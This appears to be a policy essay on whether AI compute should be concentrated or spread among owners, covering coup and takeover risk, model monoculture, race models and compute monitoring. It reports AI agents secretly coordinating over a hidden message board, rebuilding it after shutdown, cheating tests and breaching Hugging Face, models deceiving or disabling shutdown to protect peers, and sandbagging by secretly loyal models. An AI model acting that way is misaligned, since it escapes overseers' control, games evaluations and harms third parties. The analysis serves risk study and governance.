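A person trying to seize power could hide how capable their AI is. *AI-enabled coups* noted in 2025 that developers had no duty to disclose what their unreleased models could do. A model secretly loyal to its owner could also deliberately do badly on tests, leading outsiders to underestimate the owner's power.

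People who did notice might still wait. Plotters try to make their success look inevitable, because few people want to be the first to resist a coup they expect to succeed. A cloud company with large government contracts would have another reason to hope that someone else acted. The analysis recommends telling independent auditors, many employees and legislators from every major party how developers are using their compute. It also suggests having AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. These measures would give potential opponents the same information at the same time, making it easier for them to act together.

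An unauthorised AI system is easier to act against than a head of state, but it may be harder to notice. In May 2026, OpenAI agents taking internal tests began leaving each other messages in a software repository. Staff noticed about two months later, when the activity caused an outage. OpenAI shut down the message board on July 4, and the agents rebuilt it by another method within days, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*. They went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were involved.

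The agents were looking for answers to their tests, some of which were impossible without internet access, as Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*. The developer was in the best position to see what was happening, but it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The episode offers some support for independent owners, since a separate company was the first to make the breach public, but the agents were already inside that company's systems by then. These agents weren't trying to seize power, and a system that was would have had more reason to hide its activity.

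### Many owners, few independent models

Owners can stop an AI takeover only if at least some of their own AI systems keep working for them. Separate ownership doesn't ensure this, because ten companies with ten data centers may all run copies of the same model. Every copy would then share any flaw from training, and if the model acted against its users in some situation, it might do so in all ten data centers at once.

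As a hypothetical example, suppose each of five owners has an AI system with a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If they are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. Now suppose the five use different models, but there is a 2% chance of a common flaw that disables them all. The chance of total failure is then at least 2%, and adding more owners whose systems share the flaw would not bring it below that.

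Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one model by many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2021 demonstration that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user yet leave society worse off because everyone makes the same mistakes. Later work found that systems built from shared components tend to reject the same people.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models made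 very similar errors even when they came from different companies.

The same researchers simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap, but the employers' decisions were clearly not independent.

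Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. This is probably because all three models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar training on human feedback and have similar designs.

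*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on how much one would expect from independent models. Two students who have never met will often fall for the same trick question. Allowing for such questions in the baseline can greatly change how much monoculture researchers find, and so can the choice of models to compare. Giving the same wrong answer is also very different from turning on one's owners together. But shared training data and methods could cause both, so anyone relying on independent models for defense can't assume they have them.

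Similar errors also weaken the case for having one company's AI monitor another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the system it watches could likewise let a dangerous action through.

Separately trained models can also fail together because their developers rely on the same outside service. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each trained their own models, but all four had incidents in which their models broke into real systems during tests run by one contractor, Irregular. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson said that the same security problems lay behind Google's incident and similar ones at other developers. Google's model stopped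 once it identified the systems as belonging to real companies.

Using models from different developers, trained on different data and tested by different people, makes it much less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that at least one will. If five independent models each have a 10% chance of failing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fail, compared with 10% if all five owners share one model. The case for independent models therefore depends on how big an advantage a takeover needs. Independence is worthwhile if the other four systems can contain the one that fails, but not if a single hostile system can take over by itself.

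### Would AI systems keep one another in check?

Some people hope that AI systems would restrain each other as people do. James Madison designed the American constitution so that ambitious officials would check one another. An AI system might likewise help stop a rival's takeover, because it could expect the rival to shut it down or take its chips after winning.

One reply is that Madison's system works because individuals are weak. A would-be dictator needs thousands of helpers, and other people can see the recruiting and organise against it. An AI system can copy itself instead of recruiting. The copies may share memories and aims, and they don't need to persuade each other to join. A balance among such systems would last only if every serious attempt by one to expand were caught by the others, including attempts using hidden or stolen chips.

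Copying does have limits. A system confined to one owner's data center can't copy itself indefinitely. Copies that do different work for long enough might also develop different aims and stop trusting each other. But a system that could break into other data centers would escape the first limit.

Recent evidence shows that copies of an AI model can work together without being instructed to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents had used their unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents took part in the wider effort to cheat on tests and 700 in the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. One unreleased model was the main cause, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident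 and the road ahead* (2026), and the company had reduced its models' safeguards for the tests. All of this happened inside one company, so it is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would join forces.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more relevant to that possibility. In its experiments, models learned about their past dealings with another AI system and then had a chance to protect it from being shut down. The eight models tested came from American and Chinese developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. All of them protected the other system at least some of the time, though nobody had asked them to. Some gave misleading answers or disabled the shutdown process, and the models were more protective of systems that had cooperated with them. Protecting another system in an experiment is very different from helping it seize power, but it is a bad sign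 for a plan in which AI systems must report each other and shut each other down.

A stable balance among AI systems might not protect people either. Rival systems could decide that they would lose too much by fighting and divide the world's resources among themselves. People would be safe only if enough of those systems still acted on their behalf.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison of centralised and decentralised AI development. It covers racing, concentration of power and security. The paper is about developers, not chip owners, and the number of one doesn't determine the number of the other, since one project could rent chips from many companies and several projects could share a cloud. But merging the American developers would probably bring much of their compute under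 one authority.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it might spend more time on safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be modest, because governments could also slow a race through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, since companies inspect each other's products and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect of pooling compute on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling could speed up American work and give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own compute in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A merged project could also be bureaucratic and less inventive. If its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, stopping to make the technology safer would be politically difficult.

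The project would concentrate power because it would have more resources than any one developer has now, and no competitor would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and it would probably work more closely with the president. Officials could require it to let many companies sell its models, or put it under independent oversight. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition because a powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company that withholds its products loses customers to competitors.

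A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's security experts. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, and a very large project could have more of them than several small ones. Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, because a thief needs to steal from only one developer. This argument is strong if the developers' models are similarly capable, since one theft would be enough to spread the technology.

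Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and say that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They haven't modelled the trade-off between the risks, and they put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many people do.

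Their conclusion depends heavily on that estimate. If the risk of an AI takeover is 8%, a merger that removed a fifth of it would lower the danger by 1.6 percentage points, and even a small increase in the risk of dictatorship could cancel the benefit. If the risk is 50%, the same merger would lower it by 10 points. Someone with the higher estimate could accept everything Forethought writes about dictatorship and still prefer one project. But they would have to believe that merging reduces the risk of AI takeover, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would reduce it much, because a merger could intensify the race with China.

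## Comparing the two arrangements on worked cases

Forethought compared one project with several but did not combine the risks in a single calculation. A very simple one shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose *N* owners hold equal shares of the world's compute. Over some period, each has a probability *q* of being the source of a takeover attempt, either by its leaders or by its AI systems. An attempt from a share of 1/*N* succeeds with probability *s*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

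1 − (1 − *qs*)^*N*

Nobody knows the real values of *q* and *s*, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose *q* is 2%. With one owner, the chance of an attempt is 2%. With five owners, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6%, and with fifty it is 64%. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same arithmetic, which on its own would make a single owner the safer choice.

But attempts can fail. If a sole owner's attempt succeeds 90% of the time, because nobody of similar strength opposes it, the total risk is 1.8%. With five owners, each facing resistance from the other four, the chance that an attempt succeeds, *s*, might fall to 10%. An attempt is then almost five times as likely, but the total risk drops to 1.0%. If *s* is instead 50% however small the owner's share, the total risk rises to 4.9% with five owners and 39% with fifty.

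### How fast the chance of success must fall

When the risks are small, two successful attempts rarely coincide, so the total risk is roughly *N* × *q* × *s*. Spreading compute therefore helps only if *s* falls faster than 1/*N*. If *s* is 90% with one owner, it must fall below about 18% for five owners to be safer, and below 1.8% for fifty.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Total risk, 1 owner | 5 owners | 50 owners |
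|---|---|---|---|
| 90% divided by *N*² | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 90% divided by *N* | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 90% for a sole owner, 10% for anyone else | 1.8% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 90% for a sole owner, 50% for anyone else | 1.8% | 4.9% | 39% |

When *s* stays at 10% for everyone but a sole owner, five owners are safer than one, but fifty are much more dangerous. So someone can favor several owners without favoring as many as possible.

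If an owner's chance of taking over equaled its share of the world's compute, spreading compute among more owners would make almost no difference. For spreading to help much, defenders have to keep each owner's chance below its share. They might manage this, because an owner with a fifth of the compute faces four times as much if the others act together. But the others may hesitate, and better algorithms can make up for a smaller share of chips.

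*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* in effect argues that *s* hardly falls at all, because a small holder with a cheap enough weapon endangers everyone. This argument is more convincing for mass killing than for takeover, so the two dangers need different values of *s*, and the best number of owners may differ too.

The number of owners could also change *q*. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single AI project, argues that great power corrupts mainly by freeing people from the social pressures that keep others decent, and that a dominant organisation may attract people who want to control it. If these effects raised a sole owner's *q* from 2% to 10%, its total risk would be 9%, and five owners would be safer even if half of their attempts succeeded. But competition could also make each developer more reckless, an effect economists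 have recently begun to model.

### Published models of competing developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a published answer on how many AI developers is safest. In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future profits, but each lab considers only its own potential losses when deciding how much risk to add. It keeps the full benefit of finishing early, including better odds of winning the market.

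A lab is therefore less willing to wait when it has more rivals. With two labs, each accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of danger, by at least 0.05. The threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four. The outcomes below cover the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

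| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Labs bound by a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the three-lab figure at 75% to match another group's scenario and calculated the rest from there, so these probabilities aren't forecasts. In a second version that starts from 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures, since total risk rose with each added lab, up to five labs, when Gan gave each lab its own fixed amount of hazard.

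Gan considers only loss of control over AI, so the results have no bearing on a coup. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, whereas the dispute about ownership is partly over how to divide existing chips. The model also assumes that a catastrophe at one lab destroys them all, so the other labs' compute can never contain it. In the *N*-owner calculation, this amounts to assuming that *s* doesn't fall, which is what people who favor spreading compute deny. The model gives a good reason to think competition raises *q*, but it can't show that more owners are more dangerous overall.

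It also suggests that the number of labs may matter less than whether anyone can limit their speed. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while a rule that limits the pace of all three lowers it to 6%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Labs would also slow to that pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

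A second model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), is closer to the case of dividing a given stock of chips, because it assumes that firms split a fixed pool of resources. Each firm must choose between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives is higher. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a summary of the work (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

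That critical number also determines whether extra compute improves or reduces safety. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can lower the risk, because they can put resources into safety work as well as speed, but with many firms it raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project that competes with private ones.

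Both models favor fewer developers, or tighter rules on them, as protection against AI that escapes control. Neither includes a leader who wants to seize power, and that risk is the main reason Forethought leans towards several projects. Governments also can't freely choose the number of developers, because rising training costs will tend to reduce it, although Forethought argues that it need not fall to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could still cover its costs.

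### When the owners run the same AI

The *N*-owner calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that all five owners run copies of one AI model, which has a 2% chance of turning against them. The copies would act together, so the chance of an attempt would fall from 9.6% to 2%. But an attempt would use all the compute, so *s* would return to 90%. The total risk would be 1.8%, the same as with a sole owner.

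Partly independent models keep some of the benefit. If half of each owner's 2% risk comes from a common flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 1.4%, assuming *s* is 10% for an owner whose AI fails alone. If *s* were 50%, five independent models would have a 4.9% risk, and sharing one model would be safer.

Human plots don't coincide in this way, since using the same software wouldn't lead five chief executives to start plotting on the same day. But an executive who had built a secret loyalty into that software could command the compute of all five companies.

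### Size, alliances and time

In practice, owners hold very unequal amounts of compute. Suppose one owner has half the compute and a 60% chance of success, while four others each have an eighth of the compute and a 5% chance. With *q* still at 2%, the total risk is 1.6%, and three-quarters of it comes from the largest owner. Adding more small owners would do little to reduce the risk from the largest one.

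Compute is reasonably well spread across developers but hardly at all across host countries. Economists often measure concentration by converting unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. By this measure, the five leading developers' use of compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to that of about 4.5 equal users. The countries where chips are located are equivalent to fewer than two equal hosts, because the United States has 72% of the total.

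Owners can also form alliances. Five owners can form ten pairs, each with 40% of the compute, and fifty can form 1,225. *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns that a handful of projects might collude until they were effectively one. But a conspiracy between companies would involve more people who could expose it. Alliances also help defenders, and the low value of *s* with five owners depends on the other four allying.

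The formula also leaves out time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that watch each other and choose how fast to develop AI. If the danger is great enough, the firms can sustain mutual restraint but not an all-out race. But when firms can hide new capabilities until release, a longer delay lets one firm build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

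Such a delay matters a lot at the current rate of growth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which means it doubled about every six months. A competitor that learned of a plot six months late could face twice as much computing power as it had prepared for.

### The head of the largest AI company plots to seize power

OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute at the end of 2025, but its 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about a tenth of those running worldwide, and it rented nearly all of them. If OpenAI's chief executive tried to use them for a coup, the cloud companies that owned them could cut off its access, and other developers could use their own AI to help stop the coup.

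The cloud companies would have to discover a plot and then act against a very valuable customer. OpenAI, for example, committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. This check may also weaken, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A plot at the top of Google would not face this check, because Google owns the chips its AI lab uses and many more.

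The result under concentration depends on what governments concentrate. If they leave the companies separate and put inspectors in the data centers, an honest inspector might notice the plot. But inspectors who check mainly for forbidden training runs could easily miss it, since a plotter might need only existing models. If governments merge the companies, the head of the merged project becomes something like the sole owner in the calculation, so competing companies are the better protection in that case. The outcome depends on whether someone who doesn't answer to the plotter has the technical power to stop the chips.

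### A government commandeers every data center on its soil

The number of companies matters much less here, because one government can give the same order to all the data center owners, whether there are five or fifty. The United States could do this for the 72% of AI compute that it hosts, and could also press American companies to hand over their machines abroad.

Separate owners would still cause some delay. Soldiers who occupy a building still need passwords, model weights and cooperative engineers to run the AI inside it. Fifty companies have more people who might refuse to help than one company does, and they could wipe their machines or warn the public. Concentration would remove much of that delay.

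Only compute in other countries would remain out of reach, and there isn't enough of it to balance the American share. Capacity elsewhere would have to grow about 2.6-fold to equal current American capacity. The largest sites differ even more. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

The outcome in this case depends on which country hosts the chips, so selling American chips to more American owners would barely help. Moving chips abroad would help more, mainly by protecting other countries, but it would also give a foreign ruler more chips to seize.

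### One misaligned model serves customers on every major cloud

The big American cloud companies all host models made by other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. So a single model that turned against its users might be running on chips with several different owners. The important factors in this case are which models people are using and who can shut them off.

Having several owners would make a takeover attempt easier to notice but harder to stop. Suppose five cloud providers run the model, and each has an independent 90% chance of spotting the attempt and shutting down its copies in time. At least one is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all five do is only 59%, and one surviving group of copies might be enough to continue the attempt. A single operator would have a 90% chance of shutting down every copy.

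Five operators with a shared emergency procedure could do better than one if the first to notice a problem can warn the others quickly and they trust the warning. The developer might also be able to withdraw the model from every cloud, unless it had published the weights or the model had copied itself elsewhere. Without a shared procedure, a single operator has the advantage, provided it is watching and isn't relying on the same model to detect problems. Customers who use several unrelated models would at least have some working AI left.

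### A stolen model runs on small, unregistered clusters

A thief first needs a model worth stealing, and having several developers provides more targets. If one heavily guarded project had a 20% chance of losing its weights and three smaller projects had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one theft would be 20% with the single project and 27% with the three smaller ones. The single project would carry the higher risk if it attracted a much more determined attack.

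After the theft, compute limits what the thief can do. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could run roughly one copy of a model for every 1,700 that OpenAI could run with all of its 2025 capacity. If the defenders have models of similar quality, an AI running on such a cluster is very unlikely to take over a country by itself. It could still help design a weapon or use the cluster as a base for breaking into other machines. People who expect weapons with no good defense therefore worry more about this case than about the other three.

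Concentration would make the cluster illegal and leave fewer chips available to build it, but governments have struggled to track chips even under today's narrower export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Its other evidence on diverted chips comes mainly from public indictments and journalism, which usually appear after the chips have moved.

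The thief holds the chips and uses them directly, so no cloud company can cut off access by closing an account. The manufacturer could limit the danger by keeping records of its buyers or building restrictions into the hardware. The host government has the legal power to shut down the cluster, but must first find it.

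## Monitoring compute that is spread out

How hard a hidden cluster is to find depends partly on whether its compute is divided among many owners or many sites. One doesn't require the other, since a single company can train a model across data centers in several states, and fifty companies can keep their chips in one building. Having fifty owners in a large building makes inspection only a little harder, because inspectors can still see the building on a satellite image and visit it. Inspection becomes much harder if a single owner moves the same chips into a thousand back rooms.

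### Owners and sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties supply the compute and how many sites it spans. It calls a run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them.

| | Compute at one site | Compute at many sites |
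|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | No known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

INTELLECT-1 is a fairly small model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet, using chips on several continents. Prime Intellect approved each contributor in advance, so the run was not fully decentralised. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised run.

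The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests using neutral data centers, which rival governments would build and guard together, for especially sensitive work. These sites would spread ownership without making inspection any harder, but the host country could still seize them.

Companies distribute training mainly because one place may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts and uses 100 times as much computation as any run known at the time. The run would use 23 large data centers joined by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Each site would draw more than 400 megawatts on average, enough for over 300,000 American homes. Inspectors would have more work visiting 23 sites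 instead of one, but sites that large would still be conspicuous.

Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to strengthen the leading developers, because it lets them keep growing when local electricity runs short.

### Training over the internet

Decentralised training is harder for inspectors to monitor because each contributor may have only a few chips. Until recently, slow connections made it impractical. Chips training a model together usually each work on different data and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

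Newer methods need far less communication because each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results, and they send only the most important changes in compressed form. INTELLECT-1's contributors worked separately for 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results. These shortcuts waste some computation. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among eight groups is like losing a third of the compute, and that a run with 10,000 groups might need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

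The largest decentralised training run of 2026, measured by computation, produced Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable chips could join or leave. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model has 72.7 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A standard estimate of training compute, six times the parameters times the tokens, gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

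Other runs in 2026 trained larger models or had more participants than Covenant-72B but used less compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports an early training run for a model with 100 billion parameters. The run used only 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. At 30% of peak speed, those chips would need more than three years to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. That run trained Pluralis-8B with about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

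### How far behind the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, which at 5 × 10²⁶ operations was the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. Some newer models may have used more than Grok 4. A forum estimate in *model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 2,700 times Covenant-72B's total.

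The gap is smaller for many leading models. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, which is at most about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B used. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. A commenter points out that Anthropic's most capable models probably used more, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require.

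Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubted that they would catch up this decade, because gathering enough chips is harder than linking them. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, in 100 days.

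Growth has since been much slower than 20-fold, at least among published runs. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model, and the later projects in 2026 were smaller.

For now, the gap is reassuring for people who want to monitor frontier training but discouraging for anyone who hopes volunteers could build a model to resist a usurper. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Defenders with a model of that quality would be badly outmatched by a developer's newest one. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could help keep power from becoming too concentrated, but they expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any better method volunteers invent.

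### Finding and stopping decentralised work

Governments often base reporting rules on the amount of computation in a training run. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide one large run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small job. The companies would have trouble noticing this unless they shared information about their customers. Rahman finds that larger runs cost more to hide, and that chip registries and location checks would help inspectors more than watching internet traffic would.

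*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a broader objection from the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling the world's networked computers. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. The paper itself warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if decentralised training keeps growing. But better communication methods only change how chips are connected. A large run still needs just as many chips, which someone has to buy and very few factories make.

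Running finished models may be harder to monitor than training them. Copies of a model can work on separate tasks without constantly exchanging results, so they don't need to be in one place. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small sites running AI could together rival a large data center while each is too small to detect. A usurper who wanted an AI workforce might therefore not need a conspicuous data center. But Kryś and colleagues point out that the specialized chips needed to run models at scale are mostly in big clusters that few people can afford.

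Stopping a decentralised run could also be difficult. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate directly and the rest carry on if one fails, so no company could switch off the whole network. Covenant-72B was far from fully peer-to-peer. Its participants exchanged results through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a program called a validator chose whose results to include in each round. A government could have interrupted the run by going to Cloudflare or whoever operated the validator, without finding all 20 participants. It would have had to act before training ended, because the developers then published the weights for anyone to copy.

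Pluralis-8B's design made the model harder to steal and the run harder to stop. Each participant held only one part of the model, so a thief who took one machine would not have had a working AI. But the run could continue when participants left, so a regulator would have had to reach many of them to stop it.

### What a power meter can reveal

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they can learn something about what it is doing without trusting the operator. Chips that train a model together synchronize their work, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulations, the software caught at least 96% of training runs disguised as inference, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two power readings a second.

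Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training, and only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required about two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

These results suggest that a cheap meter could make secret training at a declared site both risky and expensive, though only a trial in real data centers could confirm this. Monitoring widely spread compute would also require many meters. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so an agency that monitored 1,000 innocent sites would get about one false alarm a day. A meter that can distinguish training from inference also cannot show whether a model is answering customers or planning a coup.

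### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors have to find a site before they can put a meter on it, and chips that report their location could help. GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside most data centers, and people can fake them. The leading alternative is location verification, in which a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, requests a freshly signed reply from the chip, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

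Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. In general,

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and signing takes the chip some time. If those delays took up 4 of the 10 ms, the chip would be within 600 km, but the landmark measures only the total time. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but making it seem nearer would require another device that could sign with the chip's key. A cautious verifier should also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond and would widen the limit to 1,500 km.

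Even a loose limit on a chip's location can be useful. Suppose an exporter has permission to send a chip to Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. If the chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. The method is much less useful near a border, because an extra 30 km adds only 0.3 ms to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can easily hide that.

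The system would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Updating the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s with servers rented from Google.

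A location check doesn't show what a chip is running or who is using it. A company's chips would pass every check even if its chief executive were using them to plan a coup, and so would chips running a misaligned model in a registered data center. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor would pass too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has warned that developers could get round location checks by renting capacity abroad. The method is also too imprecise to show whether 10,000 chips are in one hall or spread across 625 rooms in the same region.

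Location checks would help most against a thief with a hidden cluster. If a registry lists every chip and a large number stop responding, investigators know who last owned them and that something may be wrong. Missing responses alone are weak evidence, since chips also break, lose their connections and go into storage.

### Smuggling and Nvidia's tracking tool

Smugglers often start with a legal sale. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, has too few resources to follow many of these shipments.

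In one of the largest cases under investigation, American and Singaporean authorities are examining whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. The research group C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has counted every chip that Megaspeed deployed.

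Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began in December 2025 as an optional service to help customers manage their data centers. Customers install a program that sends data from their chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but smugglers could choose not to install it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool can also use attestation to confirm that hardware is genuine on the two latest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can only monitor chips, and Nvidia stressed at its launch that it could not disable them, according to Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

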